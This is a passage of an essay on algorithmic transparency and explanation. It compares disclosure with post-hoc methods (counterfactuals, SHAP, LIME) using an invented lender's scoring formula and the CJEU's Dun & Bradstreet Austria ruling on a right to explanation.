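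Disclosure remained part of policy. Also in 2019, Idaho passed H118, a law on programs that assess defendants before trial. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) presents it as a broad requirement to disclose both models and data. The law covers only one kind of program in one state, though.

### Why explanation gained ground

One reason was that seeing a system does not always mean understanding it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. A person may see how a system works but have no power to change it. An organisation can bury the important file under thousands of unimportant ones. A system may also change before anyone finishes studying it, which is a serious problem for software that its owner updates weekly. Ananny and Crawford want critics to examine the people and institutions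 around a system as well as its inner workings. These limits do not favour the owner's explanation over disclosure, however, because an explanation can also leave its readers powerless or go out of date.

The owner's choice of model partly determines how much complexity obstructs outsiders. Rudin and colleagues point out that simple models, built on age and past crimes, predict reoffending as well as complicated ones. A judge could memorise such a model and work out the score without a calculator, so anyone who saw the model would be able to understand it. Nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a chatbot, so the argument from complexity is much stronger for chatbots.

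In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that releasing source code is not sufficient for accountability, because even experts often cannot predict from code what a program will do, and because an office can publish one program and run another. They also argued that it is not necessary, since computer science offers other ways to check a decision. An agency could first publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which keeps the rule secret but makes any later change detectable. After each decision, the agency would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data and reveals nothing else about the rule.

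Busuioc and colleagues count this among the arguments that moved policy away from disclosure. That seems fair for source code, but Kroll and colleagues proposed a proof that outsiders can verify, which is very different from an explanation that they have to trust. The proof would have revealed whether an agency applied its rule to some people and not others, but somebody would still have to inspect the rule itself to judge whether it was sensible.

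Kroll and colleagues also raised the objection that officials use most, which is that disclosure helps people to cheat. If a tax office announced that it audits everyone who claims more than a certain amount in expenses, dishonest taxpayers would claim slightly less. Gaming does happen: Uber drivers have used online forums to coordinate against the company's software. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a disclosure makes harmful gaming much more likely only under four conditions:

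1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is cheap enough to be worth their while.
4. The change gets them a better result without making them any more deserving of it.

The tax example meets all four conditions. Most of COMPAS does not, because defendants cannot undo past arrests. Some of its questionnaire might, because a defendant could lie about, for example, how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage. But a defendant who is willing to lie can probably guess the better answer without seeing the weights.

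Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who led the reconstruction of COMPAS, also argues that if the criteria are good, people who try to game them do what the system's designers wanted. Busuioc and colleagues adopt this argument. Someone who pays off an overdraft to raise her credit score has become a safer borrower. Criteria that are easy to game are often poor ones, such as how much water a benefit claimant uses. The argument works well for credit but much less well for tax audits and airport security, where investigators have to look for indirect signs of something people are hiding. A tax office can reasonably keep such signs from the public while showing them to an auditor. It can also publish what kind of model it uses and what data the model was trained on, since taxpayers cannot change either.

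Without trade secrecy, companies may not invest in a system that competitors can copy for free. Rudin and colleagues accept that a product like COMPAS, which took years of research, would normally deserve some protection, but they doubt that criminal justice needs this incentive, because academics have developed equally accurate models that anyone can use. Cofone and Strandburg add that when a government commissions a system, it can pay for the research in the contract. The argument for secrecy is stronger when an agency buys a finished product that the company also sells to others. Competitors can normally take a product apart to learn how it works, which limits how long a trade secret lasts, but they can rarely do this with a scoring system that runs on somebody else's computers.

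Most people who receive a decision want to know why they got it and what they can do about it, and seeing the code helps with neither. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use a distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Information that people cannot understand or use is only nominally transparent. This is probably the best reason for wanting explanations, but Murray-Rust and colleagues also find most work on explainable AI too technical for laypeople, too narrow, and unconnected to any means of changing the outcome.

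Some recent writers go further and defend a degree of opacity. Herrera and Calderón's *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) proposes governing opacity instead of eliminating it. Under this proposal, organisations first remove avoidable opacity, such as missing documentation and unexplained refusals, then set limits on what remains, and finally ask the public to trust institutions that oversee the system. In one of the paper's examples, radiologists use a model that even its developers cannot interpret. The hospital forbids the model to work alone, documents each diagnosis, gives patients a plain explanation and lets them consult a human expert.

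Herrera and Calderón compare this with vaccines, which people trust without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is good, but it supports less opacity than it first appears to. People can reasonably trust a vaccine because regulators have examined the trial data. They would have little reason to trust it if regulators had seen only the manufacturer's leaflet. Herrera and Calderón do want audits and outside certification, so they are best read as defending systems that are opaque to the public but that somebody else can inspect.

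### The argument against explanation as a substitute

Busuioc and colleagues accept that explanations can help people to understand a system and engineers to repair one. They object to explanation in place of disclosure, and their argument has four premises:

1. Once an explanation counts as transparency, opening the box seems needless, and secrecy looks legitimate.
2. The target of transparency selects what goes into the explanation.
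3. Nobody outside checks the explanation against the system.
4. Courts, regulators and other forums therefore reason from the target's own account.

The COMPAS case partly supports the claim that explanation makes disclosure seem needless. The Wisconsin court mentioned Northpointe's guide directly after conceding that the scores are not self-explanatory, and then accepted the secrecy. But the guide only made the secrecy easier to accept. It did not cause it, because Northpointe was keeping its formula secret before explainable AI became fashionable. A duty to explain can even work against secrecy. O'Shaughnessy describes American credit rules that require lenders who refuse an applicant to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Such rules may lead lenders to choose models they can understand.

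Disclosure can also help people who cannot read code, because experts can examine a system for them. This happened in the COMPAS dispute, as Busuioc and colleagues would expect. ProPublica's reporters analysed the scores, Rudin's group found a flaw in the reporters' method, and Barenstein found one in their data, all work that most defendants could not have done themselves. But COMPAS was unusually famous, and few systems attract so many qualified critics. The subtitle of Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019) is "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience", and a small town's parking software is unlikely to have such an audience.

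The most secure of the four premises is that the target selects the content. An owner who writes the explanation does this almost by definition, and the methods for explaining complex models leave the owner further choices. The law can narrow the selection by prescribing what an explanation must contain, as the credit rules do. Disclosure can also be selective, as when ProPublica got scores and criminal histories but not the questionnaire answers.

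Forums sometimes reason from the target's account, but rarely from that alone. The Wisconsin court took its description of how COMPAS works from the company, but based its warnings on doubts raised by ProPublica, academics and studies for other states. The company's account was decisive on the one matter for which the court had no other source.

The weakest premise is that nobody checks. Without having the model, states commissioned studies of COMPAS's accuracy, ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants went on to do, and Rudin's group tested the company's published formula and found that it did not seem to fit. Regulators can sometimes demand more than outsiders can get, and the EU's AI Act gives some of them access to source code. Busuioc and colleagues partly allow for this, since they object to explanations "in the absence of any external check". But nothing about explanation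 itself rules out such a check, and whether one exists depends on the institutions involved.

Their conclusion that a target's explanation fails as a basis for accountability therefore holds only when nobody independent can compare the explanation with the system. Without access, even a good check may be inconclusive. Rudin's group could show that Northpointe's formula was probably misleading, but not what the right formula was. An auditor with access to the model could have found out quickly, without the company having to publish anything.

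## What a lender can choose when it explains its own model

Rudin's group suspected that Northpointe's account of its formula was wrong. But an owner can also mislead people with an explanation in which everything is true, by choosing which true things to mention. An invented lender shows how much choice the usual methods leave. It gives every loan applicant a score and approves anyone who reaches 100:

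score = 2 × (income in thousands of euros) + 3 × (years in current job) − 4 × (missed payments) − 20 × (1 if the applicant lives in district P, otherwise 0)

One applicant earns 48,000 euros, has been in her job for four years, has missed two payments and lives in district P. Her score is 96 + 12 − 8 − 20 = 80, so the lender refuses her. If she lived anywhere else, she would have scored 100 and got the loan. The lender keeps its formula secret, and she asks for an explanation.

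Computer scientists have developed several methods for answering her. Three popular ones are counterfactual explanations, Shapley values and local surrogate models. All three are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after the decision. None requires the lender to publish its model. The model here is simple enough to check every explanation by hand, though real lenders may use far more complicated ones.

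### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people these explanations under EU data-protection law. They argued that people want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires them to follow a model's internal logic. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the law's requirements in a case about a credit score.

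The applicant is 20 points short. Any one of three changes would have brought approval:

- an income of 58,000 euros instead of 48,000;
- 11 years in her job instead of four;
- an address outside district P.

Clearing both missed payments would have added only 8 points. The lender can therefore tell her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income of 58,000 euros. It does not have to mention the district, and she has no way of knowing that her address lowered her score by as much as another 10,000 euros of income would have raised it.

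Wachter and colleagues warn against reading too much into such an answer. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect. They expect large statistical studies to be better than explanations of single decisions at finding systematic bias.

To choose among the possible changes, they look for the smallest one. A program searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

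λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the result she wants and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature typically varies among applicants. (A feature is one of the facts that the model uses.) Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale.

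The scale used to measure distance affects which change the lender tells the applicant about. Suppose the deviation is 8,000 euros for income and 3 years for time in the job. An extra 10,000 euros then counts as a distance of 1.25 and seven more years as 2.33, so the lender tells her about income, which has the smaller distance. At another lender, whose customers have similar incomes but have spent very different lengths of time in their jobs, the deviations might be 4,000 euros and 5 years. The distances then become 2.5 and 1.4, and the lender tells her about time in the job instead, although it uses the same formula.

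The measure fails for the district if fewer than half of the applicants live there. The median and the median deviation are then both 0, and the program has to divide by zero, so somebody at the lender must pick a substitute. A small enough number would keep the district out of the nearest counterfactual for an applicant like her, and a large enough one would put it first. Wachter and colleagues offer their measure only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

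"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance measure can change an explanation. In its experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and the counterfactuals described what would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain distance measure, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4. With a measure that adjusted for how much each feature varies, the same student needed a 2.9 and a much better exam result. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which exposed the model's bias.

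### Advice that fails

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a change in a feature is not the same as an action a person can take. Suppose the refused applicant follows the lender's advice by finding a new job that pays 58,000 euros. Her years in the job drop to zero and her score is 116 + 0 − 8 − 20 = 88, so the lender refuses her again. In a new job, she would need 64,000 euros. If she had stayed in her old job for two more years, a raise to 55,000 euros would have been enough. The lender's statement was true only if everything else stayed the same, and she had no reason to think that changing jobs would count against her.

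Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions behind such advice. The model has to stay the same while the applicant acts on the advice, but lenders routinely retrain their models. Moving in the recommended direction has to help at every step, which is not true of every model. The decision also has to be a yes or no, whereas real lenders set interest rates too. A lender could tell applicants how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most, and they might never learn that they could have qualified for a cheaper one.

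Even a well-meaning lender would struggle to give the most useful advice, because that advice depends on an applicant's health, family and plans. The lender would have to collect far more information about her, which would reduce her privacy. Barocas and colleagues suggest a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers have to their clients. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations.

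The lender could also offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. If the applicant heard all three with exact figures, she would learn that the district affects the decision. She could also work out the relative weights of three of the formula's four terms, because 10,000 euros of income, six years and eight months in a job, and an address outside district P are each worth the same number of points. Barocas and colleagues foresaw this, and doubt that firms worried about secrecy will offer so much. Counterfactual explanations become more useful to her as they disclose more of the model.

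### Shapley values

The applicant may want to know what counted against her rather than what to do next. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answer this with SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and they divide the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. The calculation goes as follows:

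1. Start from the average score of a reference group, as if nothing were known about the applicant.
2. Reveal her features one at a time, and note how much each changes the expected score.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

As a formula, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

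Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the actual output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

For a formula like the lender's, the order in which features are revealed makes no difference if the features are independent. Revealing a feature replaces the group's average with the applicant's own value, so the feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same result for linear models, which add up weighted features.

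The lender still has to choose the reference group. It could compare her with everyone who applied or with those it approved:

| Feature | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, approved applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 50 | −4 | 60 | −24 |
| Years in job | 6 | −6 | 7 | −9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −6 |
| Lives in district P | 0.2 | −16 | 0.05 | −19 |
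| Score | 110 | −30 | 138 | −58 |

Both calculations end at her score of 80. The district accounts for more than half of her shortfall when she is compared with all applicants, but income is the top reason when she is compared with approved applicants. A lender that reports only the top reason can calculate both and send her the one it prefers. Neither reason is false, because each is based on a different comparison, but she is unlikely to know that there was more than one.

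The proof that only one division is fair applies only once somebody has fixed the reference group, so it does not help her. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two population groups. Switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost the entire contribution from one feature to the other.

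American credit rules have left lenders a similar choice since 1985. Under the official interpretation, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, a lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For the invented lender, comparing her with all applicants gives exactly the SHAP figures above, with the district first. A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted. A notice could therefore read "length of residence" without adding whether it was too short.

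### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME builds a simple imitation of the model, called a surrogate, that only has to be right in that neighbourhood:

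1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text this means deleting words, and for an image greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, and report its largest weights as the explanation.

LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum adds the surrogate's squared errors over the altered copies z, and Ω penalises complexity. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

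Applied to the lender's score with all four features, this would recover the weights 2, 3, −4 and −20 exactly, because the lender's model is already simple, and so would amount to disclosure. But the lender could choose to explain its decision, approved or refused, instead of the score. Suppose the altered copies differ from her by at most 3,000 euros of income and one year in the job, and all live in district P. Even a copy with no missed payments then scores at most 97, so the lender refuses every copy. The surrogate's weights are therefore all zero, which makes it look as if nothing about her affected the decision.

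The lender could also report only the largest weight. In the formula's own units, that is the district's weight of −20. But a statistician might reasonably first multiply each weight by how much its feature typically varies. If incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000 euros, income comes to 30 points, while the district, where a fifth of applicants live, comes to 8.

Honest users of LIME face these choices too. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in the procedure, and Bordt and colleagues note that the result depends on the width of the neighbourhood and the number of copies.

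### How often explanations conflict

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen two methods give opposite answers on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

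Krishna and colleagues then tested six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and another held twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. The researchers trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and compared how the methods ranked the seven facts by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so the facts that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.

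The conflicts were generally stronger for the German loan data, possibly because its twenty features can be ordered in many more ways than seven. They were stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods' rankings of single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants thought the two conflicted and one came from SHAP, they chose the SHAP explanation two-thirds of the time. Many said they chose an explanation because of the method's theory or publication date, or because the result matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the goal is to find out whether a model does something unexpected.

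Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 percent of practitioners had no principled way to resolve such conflicts, though this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

Conflicting results don't prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the lender's case, it is true both that a higher income would have helped and that, compared with other applicants, the district counted most against this one. A data scientist can run several methods and learn from the differences, but the applicant sees only what the lender puts in one letter.

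*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of them. The developer can then control how much the methods disagree. This may spare engineers some confusion, but it makes agreement less informative to outsiders, who would normally take it as a sign that an explanation is sound.

### What contributions cannot show

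An applicant who reads that income contributed −24 points will probably conclude that earning more would help. She would be right about the invented lender's model, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference is sometimes no better than a guess for more complicated models.

Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. And if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution must depend on that feature alone. Suppose someone uses such contributions to decide whether a score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own income. Call the rate at which she correctly recognises rising scores her sensitivity, and the rate for falling scores her specificity. If the model can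 be flexible enough, then in the worst case

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the contributions and tossed a coin would do equally well.

A contribution compares the applicant with a reference group that may be very different from her, but she wants to know how a small change would affect her score. A flexible model could give more points to an income of 70,000 than to one of 48,000 and still lower the score as income rises from 48,000 to 52,000. Any contribution could come from a flexible model whose score rises as the input increases near the applicant's value, or from one whose score falls there.

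The theorem describes a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how common such failures are. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the invented lender's, for which all these methods give the right direction.

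Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of running the model many times with slightly different inputs and checking how the output changes. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a small change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do this quickly, but only for someone with access to the model. The lender has that access and could give it to an auditor, but the applicant normally has only the explanation.

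*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If income and job tenure usually rise together, for example, two models might predict defaults equally well, one relying mainly on income and the other on tenure. When the lender swaps one model for the other, the ranking must change, leave the order of the two features open, or be wrong about one of the models. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability, and it seems reasonable to demand such disclosure from a lender that sends out ranked reasons.

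*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a related result. It distinguishes necessary reasons, which are short and informative but do not always exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. In the refused applicant's case, none of the three changes was necessary in the ordinary sense of the word, because either of the other two would have been enough. Many combinations were sufficient, such as 5,000 euros more and four more years in the job, and somebody has to choose which of them to tell her.

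### When the two sides want different things

Most of these choices are harmless when everyone wants the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94 percent of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The developers had good reason to want to know this, because the program would have failed on other texts.

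Bordt and colleagues call such situations cooperative, in contrast to adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest, because the applicant may use them to challenge the decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and can defend each choice as reasonable.

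They measured how much choice this leaves the lender. For the German loan data, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably between them. In another test, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

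These demonstrations use small, well-known datasets and do not show that banks exploit the freedom to choose among explanations. Owners can also falsify explanations, but Bordt and colleagues' argument applies even to honest owners, who can choose the most convenient of many defensible explanations.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can check explanations only if she can run the model on cases she chooses, and that she then no longer needs the explanations. With the invented lender, she could submit the same application twice with different addresses and see the score change by 20 points. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are either trivial or harmful when the parties' interests are opposed.

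An examiner may not need the explanation, but the applicant still does, because she cannot run the model and wants to know what to do. A counterfactual can also be tested. If the lender says that 58,000 euros would have been enough, an auditor can check the claim by running the model once. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat such a statement as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed in the meantime. This would make the lender's advice reliable but would not require the lender to mention the district.

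### Rudin's argument for models that need no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy. By "explanation", Rudin means a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

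An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different variables. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation could predict a risk score well from race even if the score itself never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made the mistake of inferring from such an imitation that the COMPAS risk score used race, and would rather call these imitations summaries of predictions than explanations.

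For important decisions, Rudin wants models that people can understand directly. The usual objection is that these are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as income or the number of past arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance, and the researchers gained more by using understandable models to find errors in their data. In criminal justice, a computer search produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

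- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed one such explanation method, had already acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aimed for explanations that match the model closely near a single case, and suggested estimating how close the match is and reporting the estimate to the user. This partly answers Rudin's 90 percent example, because a user who knows that an explanation fits poorly can discount it, but it helps less if the lender makes the estimate.

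The fidelity argument doesn't apply to counterfactuals either, because they don't imitate the model. "An income of 58,000 euros would have been enough" is exactly true of the lender's formula but leaves most of it out. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, including that the smallest change on paper may not be the smallest for a given person. The lender's case suggests a more basic objection, that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be selective.

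The strength of Rudin's accuracy claim depends on the kind of data. Lundberg and Lee start from the opposite view, that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Rudin concedes that neural networks have a large advantage in tasks such as recognising images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Interpretable models also take more skill and computation to build, and many organisations lack the staff. Bordt and colleagues, who share much of Rudin's criticism, think requiring such models could impede innovation, and they know of no research on how well interpretable models work when their owners have something to hide.

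Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain important decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that others can judge whether the complexity is worth it. Rudin admits that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where their work would be useful.

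Rudin counts a secret model as a black box even if it is simple, so the stricter rule would apply to the invented lender. The lender's formula, once published, would be the equally accurate interpretable alternative. Lundberg and Lee agree about cases like this, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Anyone who read the formula, including residents who had never applied for a loan, would immediately see the 20-point penalty for district P.

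## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

If the invented lender did business in the EU, its refused applicant could invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the applicant has agreed to it, she can give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. Recital 71 is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

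In 2017 legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an automated decision explained. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* that it does not. They thought the law required companies to explain only how a system works in general, which they can do before deciding about anyone. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. On Wachter's reading, the lender could tell its applicant only that it considers income, time in the job, missed payments and address, while on Selbst and Powles's it would also have to say something about how she came to score 80.

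Credit agencies had a simpler defence. The German agency SCHUFA gave a customer general information about scoring but would not explain the score that had led a bank to refuse the customer a loan. Blasek (2025) recounts that the agency argued it had made no decision itself. The bank had made the decision but did not have the formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The agency could therefore owe the customer information about the logic behind the score, but the ruling did not settle how much.

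### Ten euros a month

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

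The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and that she had a very good credit rating. An operator that received such a rating would have been unlikely to refuse her a contract costing 10 euros a month. Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), later concluded that this account was very probably untrue.

A credit agency can calculate several scores for the same person. According to Blasek, SCHUFA produces six for different industries, using more than 250 criteria. Dun & Bradstreet may therefore have reported a genuine rating, rather than an invented one, that was different from the rating it supplied to the operator. The CJEU allowed for this possibility, which would have left CK worse off than the lender's applicant, who at least received true information about the decision she wanted to contest.

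In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company and gave it two weeks to provide the information or properly justify why it could not. The company sent nothing more. CK then asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to act, but the city refused because it thought the company had already told her enough. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien pointed out that the city had no power to decide this, because a final judgment had already decided the opposite. Busuioc and colleagues warn that public bodies will rely on the account given by the party they oversee, and the city did so after a court had found that account inadequate.

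### A formula and a hundred comparisons

CK appealed to the Vienna court, which now had to write the enforcement order itself. The order had to be precise enough for the court to impose a daily penalty until the company complied. The court therefore asked a university professor what CK would need in order to follow her own score. The professor listed four things:

1. the facts about her that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
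2. the mathematical formula that produced the score;
3. the value she had received for each factor;
4. the intervals within which different facts receive the same value, so that she could see, for example, at what age her value would have changed.

When CK put her values into the formula, the result had to be the score that the company had actually given her. But a company could write a formula afterwards that happens to fit one person, so the professor added a test. The company would have to list at least 100 scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, and say who had ordered them. It would then have to show how it had reached each one, or let the court pick at least 25 for it to document. It would have to justify any score that did not match the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's computer systems.

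This check is well designed because the hypothetical lender could make up many formulas that give its applicant 80 points, but it would struggle to find a false one that also fits the scores of 25 strangers a judge picked.

It would also have exposed other people's data and the formula the company wanted to protect. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires, arguing that a right to information is useless if people cannot check what they are told, because any company could then tell them something false. The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided the SCHUFA case. Meanwhile, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) and Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) suspended their own cases to wait for the answer.

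### What the judges decided

An advocate general may give the CJEU a non-binding opinion before it rules. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) concluded that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The company would have to describe its method, its criteria and how it weighted them, in terms that a layperson can understand. It would not have to hand over the algorithm, but its information would have to be complete enough for CK to check that it was true.

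The judgment of 27 February 2025 adopted most of this. The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation", because people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. This largely settled the scholars' dispute in favor of Selbst and Powles. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to obtain the result, so a general description of credit scoring is not enough. If the rating the company reported differed from the one that led to the refusal, it must explain how it arrived at the latter.

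The explanation must also let people understand which of their personal data went into the decision, and a company cannot use complexity as an excuse for not providing it. This would help the lender's applicant, because a letter stating only that an income of 58,000 euros would have been enough leaves out her address, which the lender also used. It is less certain that the lender would have to tell her that her address took 20 points off her score. The judgment doesn't expressly require a company to reveal how it weights each fact, although the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used their data. A fixed deduction for living in district P is also hard to describe as anything but a principle that the lender actually applied.

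The judges held that merely sending someone an algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept information on how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell soon after denying that the GDPR required explanations at all. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, approves of the method and cites their proposal. (The "must not" in its machine-translated title should read "need not", since the judgment does not forbid a company to publish anything.)

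The argument against sending a formula is weaker when the formula is simple. The professor had asked for a simple one, and if the company had really given equal weight to a few facts about CK, the formula would have been short and quicker to read than most explanations of it.

The other issue was trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance by law. A company that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets, or personal data about others, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

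### Who checks the explanation

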